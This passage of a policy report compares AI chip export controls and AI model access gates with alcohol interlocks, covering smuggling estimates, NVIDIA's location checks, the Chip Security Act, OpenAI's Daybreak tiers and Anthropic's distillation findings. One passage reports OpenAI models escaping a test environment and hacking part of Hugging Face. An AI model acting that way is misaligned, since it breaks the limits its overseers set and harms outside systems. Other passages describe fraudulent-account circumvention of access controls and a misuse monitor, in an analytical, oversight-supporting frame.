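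The episode is a warning for designers of AI chip controls. NVIDIA had tied the limiter to the chip, firmware and driver, but it first failed because of the company's own mistake. The limiter also exposed NVIDIA to extortion in February 2022, when hackers who had stolen its internal files demanded that it remove the limiter.

The limiter had to distinguish mining from other work. Offline licensing would avoid this weakness because a licence meter counts every clock cycle, whatever the chip is computing. Miners broke no law, and they could share their software openly and test it on a card costing a few hundred dollars. Smugglers of AI chips risk prison and would have to experiment on much more expensive hardware, but they have much more money at stake.

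### How many restricted chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Enforcement depends on sellers' checks and on investigators at BIS, the US export-control agency, rather than on the chips themselves. The number of smuggled chips therefore gives a baseline for judging any future on-chip mechanism.

Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. She does not say who made the estimate, but says that Epoch AI and CNAS have both built statistical models of the total. The modellers start with the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, which together set a minimum. They then estimate how much smuggling remains undiscovered.

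Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the documented minimum of diverted AI chips at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median modelled estimate of the total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is wide mostly because the amount of undiscovered smuggling is uncertain. If investigators had found half of all smuggling, the 300,000 documented units would imply a total of 600,000. If they had found a tenth, the total would be 3 million. Epoch AI's median implies that they found about 45%, its upper figure implies 19%, and its lower figure implies that they missed almost nothing.

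| Source | Period | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median about 140,000 |
| Figure quoted by Tavenner | 2024–2025 | Chips | Over 450,000 |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Nearly 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, modelled total | To the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 |

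The 450,000 and 660,000 figures could describe much the same smuggling if the average smuggled chip had about one and a half times the computing power of an H100 and little smuggling took place before 2024.

The earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) drew partly on online advertisements for smuggled goods. Sellers who stated their stock offered about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for individual cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called this evidence patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

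Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The documented 300,000 smuggled units equal about a quarter of the chips China bought legally or made itself, so the legal supply was about 1.2 million. Given that supply, smuggled chips would make up from a fifth to more than half of the total across the modelled range.

Customs records offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures rarely match. The countries may value goods differently, or the exporter may list a port along the way as the destination. At $30,000 a chip, the gap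 would represent at most about 107,000 chips, and it covers only the Malaysia–China route.

These figures show that at least as much computing power as 290,000 H100s has gotten past an export rule that no device enforces. They don't measure how well the rule works. Without it, Chinese companies could have bought as many chips as they could afford, so the rule may have reduced their supply even if many chips got through.

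### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. Federal agents arrested one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, on 19 March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors had filed a sealed indictment in New York against him and two associates two days earlier, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

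eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the alleged method. Liaw and one associate directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls only "Company-1", to order servers with advanced NVIDIA chips. Company-1 acted as a front, and the servers' real destination was China. The most serious charge, conspiring to violate export control law, carries up to 20 years in prison. These are allegations, and the indictment does not name Super Micro or its chief executive.

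At $30,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips, though some of the money paid for the rest of each server. One alleged scheme could make up a large part of all documented smuggling, and the documented total would depend heavily on whether investigators found the biggest rings. Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, told Tavenner that enforcement can realistically aim to disrupt large rings but cannot stop all smuggling.

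The supply chain makes such schemes hard to spot. An AI chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and each sale is another opportunity to divert it. Most manufacturing takes place outside the United States, where American investigators have less power to intervene.

Within two weeks, prosecutors announced a second case, against two US citizens and a Hong Kong national who allegedly conspired to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes NVIDIA as saying that its checks had worked, because the would-be smugglers never got chips from the company. This is evidence that the checks stopped those buyers, but it does not show how many others passed.

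NVIDIA's account of chip diversion has changed a good deal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claiming in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him telling senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing NVIDIA's chips were being smuggled into China. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), adds that he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, which does not rule out diversion without its knowledge.

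### From optional software to a requirement

NVIDIA launched Fleet Intelligence as an optional service in December 2025, Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. In May 2026, Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reported that the service had become generally available for free, and described it mainly as a way for operators to monitor their chips' health.

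NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that foreign cloud companies renting out its chips must use the tool to prove the chips' identity and location when BIS audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the requirement was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress.

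NVIDIA's announcement left out much of what determines whether a requirement works. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA gave no start date, list of chip models or consequence for companies that refuse. It also didn't give the total number of chips in use, so nobody can calculate what share of them the tool's 100,000 monitored chips represent.

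Voltgrid News also reports some technical limits. The attestation behind the tool works only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100 and other older chips. CSET estimates that timing-based location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. A well-resourced opponent might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

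The first customers to install the software will probably be those with nothing to hide. Smugglers have no reason to install it, and a diverted chip can stop reporting, so the useful signal is often a missing report. Someone has to know which chips should be reporting, notice when one stops, and send an inspector to find out whether it was sold or broke down. NVIDIA plans to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, which could help.

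Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get export approval. Drivers in Washington state were similarly willing to install interlocks when doing so let them avoid a suspension.

### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting access over the internet from a data centre in another country. A location check does not detect this because the chip stays where the export licence allows. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to prevent this.

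TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* says exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies from countries already barred from buying them. Martin says exporters need a licence to send the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The two accounts may cover different parts of one rule.

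A test based on a data centre's customers would mostly leave alone an honest Malaysian firm that serves only Malaysian clients, whereas a test based on country would make that firm apply for a licence too. Rudometkin said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced an entirely new layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". His evidence is one salesman's experience in the first weeks of the rule, but the paperwork delay he describes is similar to a false lockout because it holds up legitimate buyers.

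The rule also licenses only the shipping of a chip, not its use. Exporters must find out in advance who will rent the computing power, but a data centre's clients can change after the chips arrive. NVIDIA said it would apply the rule worldwide and asked Congress to write it into law. An agency can withdraw its own rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

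Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill would order the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies could satisfy the requirement with location signals from the chips themselves, or without a mechanism in the chip, through audits at the buyer's site or certification by a US-based company that keeps control of the chips.

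CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill written before the House committee amended it, presents this choice as an advantage for data centres that keep their machines off the internet, since they could let in auditors instead. But companies may pick the easiest method. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training who quotes the March 2026 text at length, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. An owner who knows the audit date could move or replace chips beforehand.

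The bill would require a tracker but not a mechanism that blocks a chip's use. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would be a full interlock, because it would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under the bill, a chip that had reached a forbidden country would keep running while investigators looked for it.

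The quoted words stop the Commerce Department from using this law to demand a kill switch. They do not prevent a manufacturer from building one by choice, or Congress from requiring one in a later law, so CAIS Action Fund goes too far in concluding that the bill forbids kill switches.

Rehman compares the committee's deadlines with those in the 2025 version. The last column assumes that the March text becomes law in December 2026.

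| Step | 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism for every covered chip exported | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if found appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

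The reporting rule could be the most valuable part for researchers. Companies would have to tell BIS if they found evidence of tampering, or if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. These reports would be the first systematic record of how often people try to defeat a control on AI chips. Like alcohol interlock logs, they would be incomplete, because they would cover only the chips that companies were checking.

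### The bill's route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the effort new urgency.

In July senators put the bill into a package of amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office, lists two companion measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

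Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the final approval needed to attach the three bills, and that negotiators might release the text within days.

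Until they do, the final wording is uncertain. A similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House backing. Faisal describes the current version of the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The second option could weaken the act considerably, because CSET found that inventory management tools are not secure enough to verify where a chip is. Companies could then comply by using a method that research by the act's own supporters found inadequate.

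Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, told the hearing that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. His bill would be more intrusive than tagging and is the only one of these proposals that would add a true interlock.

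### What the chip industry says

Most people will never own an AI chip, so acceptance by chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments matters most. The American industry mostly opposed the Chip Security Act. In July 2025, trade bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to order a full review of their feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

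NVIDIA belongs to the association but apparently gave Foster a different answer in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview summarised by Newsroom America, that the company's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in his account being believed, but it fits NVIDIA's earlier public statement, quoted by CAIS Action Fund, that location software is technically feasible to develop.

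The two positions can both be true, because a tool can work on some chips without anyone knowing how it will behave on hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries. The trade bodies wanted proof at global scale before any mandate, and CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody could get that proof without first deploying the tool. NVIDIA's requirement for foreign cloud companies weakens the industry's objection, because the company is about to run much the same test.

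Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, makes the fullest case against tracking. He argues that knowing where a chip is means little without knowing who is using it, that tracking features would give attackers a new way in, and that the burden would fall on law-abiding companies while smugglers evaded the tracking. He would prefer better vetting of customers and closer supervision of resellers.

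He is right about location, and the rule on remote access reflects this. He also warns that owners could route location signals through other machines, but under a timing check the added delay would make the chip look further away. His alternative, vetting by the seller, offers little protection against the seller's own staff. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that insiders at the seller arranged for the front company to place its orders. A check on the chips after delivery does not rely on those staff.

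The cost to honest companies is a fair concern, though the bill's supporters argue it could fall. If officials can verify where chips are, they have less reason to restrict exports to whole regions. Rudometkin's willingness to use Fleet Intelligence in return for approvals suggests that some sellers would accept tracking in exchange for looser restrictions. However, the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia arrived alongside the tracking tool, so exporters there currently face both.

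NVIDIA's support came late and under pressure. At the December hearing, Senator Banks accused the company of spending $5 million lobbying against his bill and now saying it was in favour. Faisal links this accusation to the previous year's fight over the GAIN AI Act. Huang said he did not recall the remark that Banks was describing. NVIDIA had strong reasons to accept a tracker that it controls, because its chief executive was facing several days of questioning about smuggling. It might not support a licence that could stop its chips from working.

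### China's suspicion of back doors

In July 2025, two months after Cotton introduced the bill, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA responded publicly that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. Transformer reports that the bill's tracking proposal seemed to have fuelled the regulator's concerns, although the bill required neither kill switches nor back doors.

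China had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, above all its wish to build up its own manufacturers. The security complaint may therefore have been partly a pretext, and the cost of the tracking bill to NVIDIA can't be determined from the complaint's timing alone. NVIDIA has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced products.

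Beijing denounced the US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains when the three chip bills joined the Senate's defence package in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint covered a ban on chip sales and limits on equipment as well as tracking, so it is little evidence of how Beijing views tracking alone.

Foreign buyers matter more to the tracking debate because the tracking would apply to them. Opponents fear that governments in Asia or the Gulf will see tracked chips as tools of American surveillance and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In 2025 Transformer judged that Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale, which would make switching expensive. No sales figures yet show customers leaving over location checks, and NVIDIA's requirement is too new for such figures to exist.

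A clause about what the law requires will not reassure a buyer who suspects a hidden switch. Foster's planned licence would give that buyer a much stronger objection, because his data centre could run only as long as an American authority allowed.

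## Controls on access to AI models already in use: company and platform records

Companies that host AI models can already refuse service to users, much as Foster's planned licence would let a government refuse service to a chip. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe their checks on users in detail but say little about how many people the checks stop or how many of those people had done nothing wrong.

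### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's server, so the developer can shut off one user without affecting others. The developer can also run a misuse classifier, a filter that flags or blocks requests and answers that look dangerous.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of these filters. Before releasing the model, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can train it further and weaken the refusals. If the developer later withdraws the download, existing copies keep working.

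In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a copy online, after which anyone could get the model without applying.

### Five kinds of gate

Companies use at least five kinds of licence-gated access, which differ in where the check takes place and what the developer can do afterwards.

| Kind of gate | Example | Where the check sits | What the developer can still do once a user has passed |
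|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Account and request | Refuse requests, withdraw approval |
| Vetted organisation | OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisation, project and request | The same, and claim costs under the contract |
| Selected customers first | GPT-6 Cyber | Organisation, project and network address | The same, with closer monitoring |
| Exclusion by country or ownership | Anthropic's ban on use in China | Account | Close accounts it detects |
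| Click-through licence | Meta's Llama 4 | Download | Sue |

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work. Ordinary accounts get standard safeguards, so the models refuse some requests that could help an attacker. Approved users get fewer refusals because defenders often need the same information.

Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes checks of the applicant's government ID and of signals such as the condition of their device. Applicants must also log in with a physical security key. According to OpenAI, the key must hold a credential that nobody can copy to another device, and it must prove which model of key it is with a signed statement, much as an AI chip does in attestation.

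The ID check ties a real person to the account, and the key makes the account harder to steal. However, an approved user could still lend someone the key.

The upper tier, Daybreak Red, is for businesses. OpenAI first approves the organisation, whose administrator then turns on access for particular projects or staff. Each request must also have the Daybreak setting switched on. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for outsiders. Under OpenAI's contract, most customers must pay third parties' costs if someone uses their approved credentials to break its terms, and the usual limits on their liability do not apply.

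The tiers open different models:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
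| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI says it is working to make Astra refuse Blue users less often, so a function may start in the stricter tier and move down later, in which case the gate delays access to it.

OpenAI's systems can still stop an approved user's request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model can refuse it. OpenAI checks both the user and the request, whereas an alcohol interlock tests only the driver's breath.

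### Restricted customers and restricted releases

GPT-6 Cyber shows why a developer might sell a model to only a few customers. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and written working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use. The owners have patched the flaws, but an attacker with the same model could look for others.

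Customers for GPT-6 Cyber need separate approval even if they already have Daybreak Red, and their requests must come from approved network addresses. OpenAI monitors the model more closely, and the model checks in with the company more often when a user makes a risky request.

Vetting customers does not protect against a model that exceeds its instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that people feared something similar could happen while they tested their own systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set, and CyberScoop reports that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident.

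The US government has also decided who gets a model first. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported on 26 June that only a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration could initially use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI agreed to the restriction but said such a process should not "become the long-term default". The restriction has since ended, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models open to users without Daybreak approval.

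Anthropic faced a more severe restriction that month, when the administration barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone only days after their public release. A likely reason is that ordinary accounts do not establish a user's nationality, so the company had no quick way to block only foreign nationals.

By 26 June, Fable had been unavailable for two weeks. That day Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable has since returned to general use. The rule that caused the June shutdown was aimed at other people, so the shutdown was a false lockout of every American user.

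### Exclusion by country, and licences on downloads

Anthropic also excludes whole countries. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it prohibits the use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to companies that are more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever they operate.

Rules that restrict access by country are hard to apply because a determined user can borrow or fake the account, payment method and network address that the company sees. Rules based on ownership are harder still, because a subsidiary in Singapore may have a local address, local staff and account records that do not mention its parent company. Data centres face a similar problem in identifying their customers under the US rule on remote access to chips.

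Click-through licences are the weakest kind of access control. Users accept a licence before downloading Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2025. The licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and it grants no rights to the models to people and companies based in the European Union. These terms may influence a large company with lawyers, but Meta has no technical means of tracking how people use the models.

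### Fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the largest published count of people getting past access controls. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect material for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from doing this to Claude.

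*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* summarises Anthropic's breakdown:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of total | What the laboratory sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents that use tools, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, coordinating tools |

The total averages about 690 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so an account might look ordinary by itself. The laboratories allegedly bought access through commercial proxy services that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic could recognise these networks only by linking accounts.

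Anthropic's figure is a minimum because it leaves out accounts the company failed to detect, just as documented smuggling cases give only a minimum for chips. Nobody can convert it into a circumvention rate without knowing the total number of accounts in use. The exclusion of China had clearly failed for these accounts, because they completed millions of exchanges. Anthropic can close the accounts it finds, but their users keep the answers they have already received.

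Just Security reports a similar allegation from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. The report does not give the number of accounts. Both accusers compete with the Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the United States to keep its export controls. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly by the time of publication.

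Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The account figures support the claim that copying occurred but do not show how much it improved the copiers' models. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for only 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

### Monitoring after the account check

Some misuse comes from users whom a company has no reason to exclude when they sign up. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method for finding it. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request looked harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it.

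The researchers compared these reports with those of a stronger, more expensive classifier. On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

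The 1% figure is not the rate at which Claude wrongly refuses lawful requests, because self-assessment is a tracker that flags a conversation after Claude has answered. The test also treats the stronger classifier's judgments as correct, so a harmless conversation counts as a success if both systems flag it.

A 1% error rate produces many false alarms when most conversations are harmless, as happens with alcohol detectors when most drivers are sober. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, self-assessment would flag about 13 harmless conversations for every harmful one ((999 × 0.01) ÷ 0.78). Anthropic can tolerate that in a system that ranks cases for human review. A classifier that blocked requests with the same error rate would stop many more lawful users than attackers.

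### Lawful users who lose access

OpenAI's help pages mention several ways a legitimate user can be locked out, but do not give the number of people affected. In the clearest case, a technical fault in OpenAI's identity verification led it to remove Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts. OpenAI apologised and asked those users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

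The verification system may let a rejected applicant try again, but support staff cannot override its decision or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, whatever the applicant's credentials.

The security key requirement can also lock people out. OpenAI said existing individual users had to have a key by 1 October 2026, although Biometric Update gave the deadline as 1 September. A user who turns off the required security settings can lose approval and must verify again. A user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose their whole ChatGPT account.

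Approved users can still have lawful requests refused. OpenAI says this may happen when a request looks offensive or is too ambiguous, and it asks users to report blocks on clearly defensive work. Those reports could partly show how often the filters make mistakes, but some users will rephrase the request or give up without reporting the block.

OpenAI's help pages also don't give the number of applicants approved or rejected, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of security researchers Daybreak turns away. Even with those numbers, someone would have to review a sample of the rejected applications to tell whether the check was strict but accurate or was wrongly excluding honest researchers.

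### Complaints from small firms and researchers

Andrew O'Shei, a software developer who teaches at a Paris university, argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) that vetting favours big companies. O'Shei accepts that unrestricted release would invite misuse, and notes that Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks already use the model for defence. But those companies depend on open-source software that volunteers often maintain without a security budget. Attackers with comparable tools could target the volunteers' code while the volunteers waited for access.

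OpenAI had already announced measures that partly address this concern. In April 2026, it listed open-source security teams among its first partners and said that access should grow with trust and safeguards (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*). In September, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Open-source maintainers can apply for the subsidy, but applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model (application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*).

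The subsidy helps with the cost but doesn't affect eligibility. A volunteer who works alone can apply for Daybreak Blue, which gives access to GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but not for Red, which includes the Cyber models. A large company can't count on buying access either, because OpenAI says a purchase does not guarantee it. O'Shei is right that the strongest tools go to established organisations first, though the main barrier for a lone maintainer is having no organisation to approve.

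Other users objected to what OpenAI would do with their data. In late October the company told Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if the members had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train a competitor on their work. Fouad Matin, who leads safety work at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Members cannot inspect how OpenAI uses the data, so they have to trust the company on this.

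Security experts complained more loudly about the government's June order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for it. According to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company, and others might read the analysis differently.

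### How long a gate keeps a capability scarce

If Stamos is right, the order blocked lawful users without denying attackers much. Restricting access to one model protects the public only to the extent that the model can do things freely available models cannot. GPT-6 Cyber's advantage may be substantial, since OpenAI says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

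OpenAI expects the margin to shrink. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening defences before strong hacking abilities become widely available, but does not estimate how long it will last.

The best available guide is Epoch AI's general estimate, from late 2025, that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November 2026, defenders would have until about early February 2027. Three months is enough to patch a browser, but probably not to update the old software at every hospital and water company that runs it.

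That estimate could be too high or too low, because Epoch AI measured general ability and hacking skill may spread faster or more slowly. Distillation could shorten the lag, because a laboratory can transfer some of a restricted model's skill to an open one by training it on the restricted model's answers. Outsiders also cannot freely test a restricted model, so they may not know when an open one has caught up.

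### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of its own new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to an announcement by Amodei quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies need to slow down at what he called a treacherous stretch.

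Press reports sometimes confuse this pause with a separate delay in training. CyberScoop opens its report by saying that a model's public release will wait six weeks, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks applies to training the next model. The release pause lasts until the classifiers improve, and the quoted announcement gives no date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported the release pause.

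The pause resembles an interlock, because release waits until a condition is met. But Anthropic chose the condition, decides whether it has been met and can end the pause at any time. The quoted announcement gives no target, such as a share of harmful requests that the classifiers must catch, so outsiders cannot check the decision. Models already released stay on sale, and because the pause covers only "general release", selected customers could still receive new ones.

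Stronger classifiers could also refuse more lawful requests, because a company can make a filter catch more harmful requests by lowering the level of suspicion at which it blocks them. A more accurate filter would catch more harmful requests without refusing more lawful ones. Anthropic could show which kind of improvement it had made by publishing the share of harmful requests caught and the share of lawful requests refused, before and after the pause.

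A pause by one company also does little to limit attackers if its competitors release similar models. Amodei hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example, but he also wants legislation. Ortutay reports that he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that a federal AI standards centre could decide when a pause is warranted, which would take that decision away from the companies.

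## Testing the comparison: what carries over from vehicles to AI

Nobody has measured how much any AI control reduces harm, but a rough formula shows what to expect if the vehicle results carried over:

Reduction in harm ≈ (coverage × effect while fitted) − displacement

Displacement is harm that moves to machines without the device. A drink-driver can take another car, and an AI developer can switch to older chips, rented chips or an open-weight model.

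### Convicted drink-drivers

About 42% of Americans convicted of drunk driving install an alcohol interlock, and the device cuts re-arrests by about 67% while it is fitted. Multiplying these gives a 28% reduction among convicted drivers. Only 15% of those arrested install one, so the same calculation gives a reduction of about 10% among them.

Both results assume that drivers without the device would have reoffended as often as those with it, and that it would work equally well on people who now avoid it. They also rely on the 67% figure, which MADD (2026) describes as a comparison with licence suspension alone. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of reviews, rated the research behind that figure at high risk of bias and called interlocks only "possibly beneficial". In the second Maryland trial, drivers who installed the device had a 51% lower risk. Using 51% instead of 67% lowers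 the two results to 21% and 8%.

The reduction also ends when the device is removed. If a driver's risk were otherwise constant for five years and he had an interlock for one of them, the 28% reduction would average less than 6% over the whole period.

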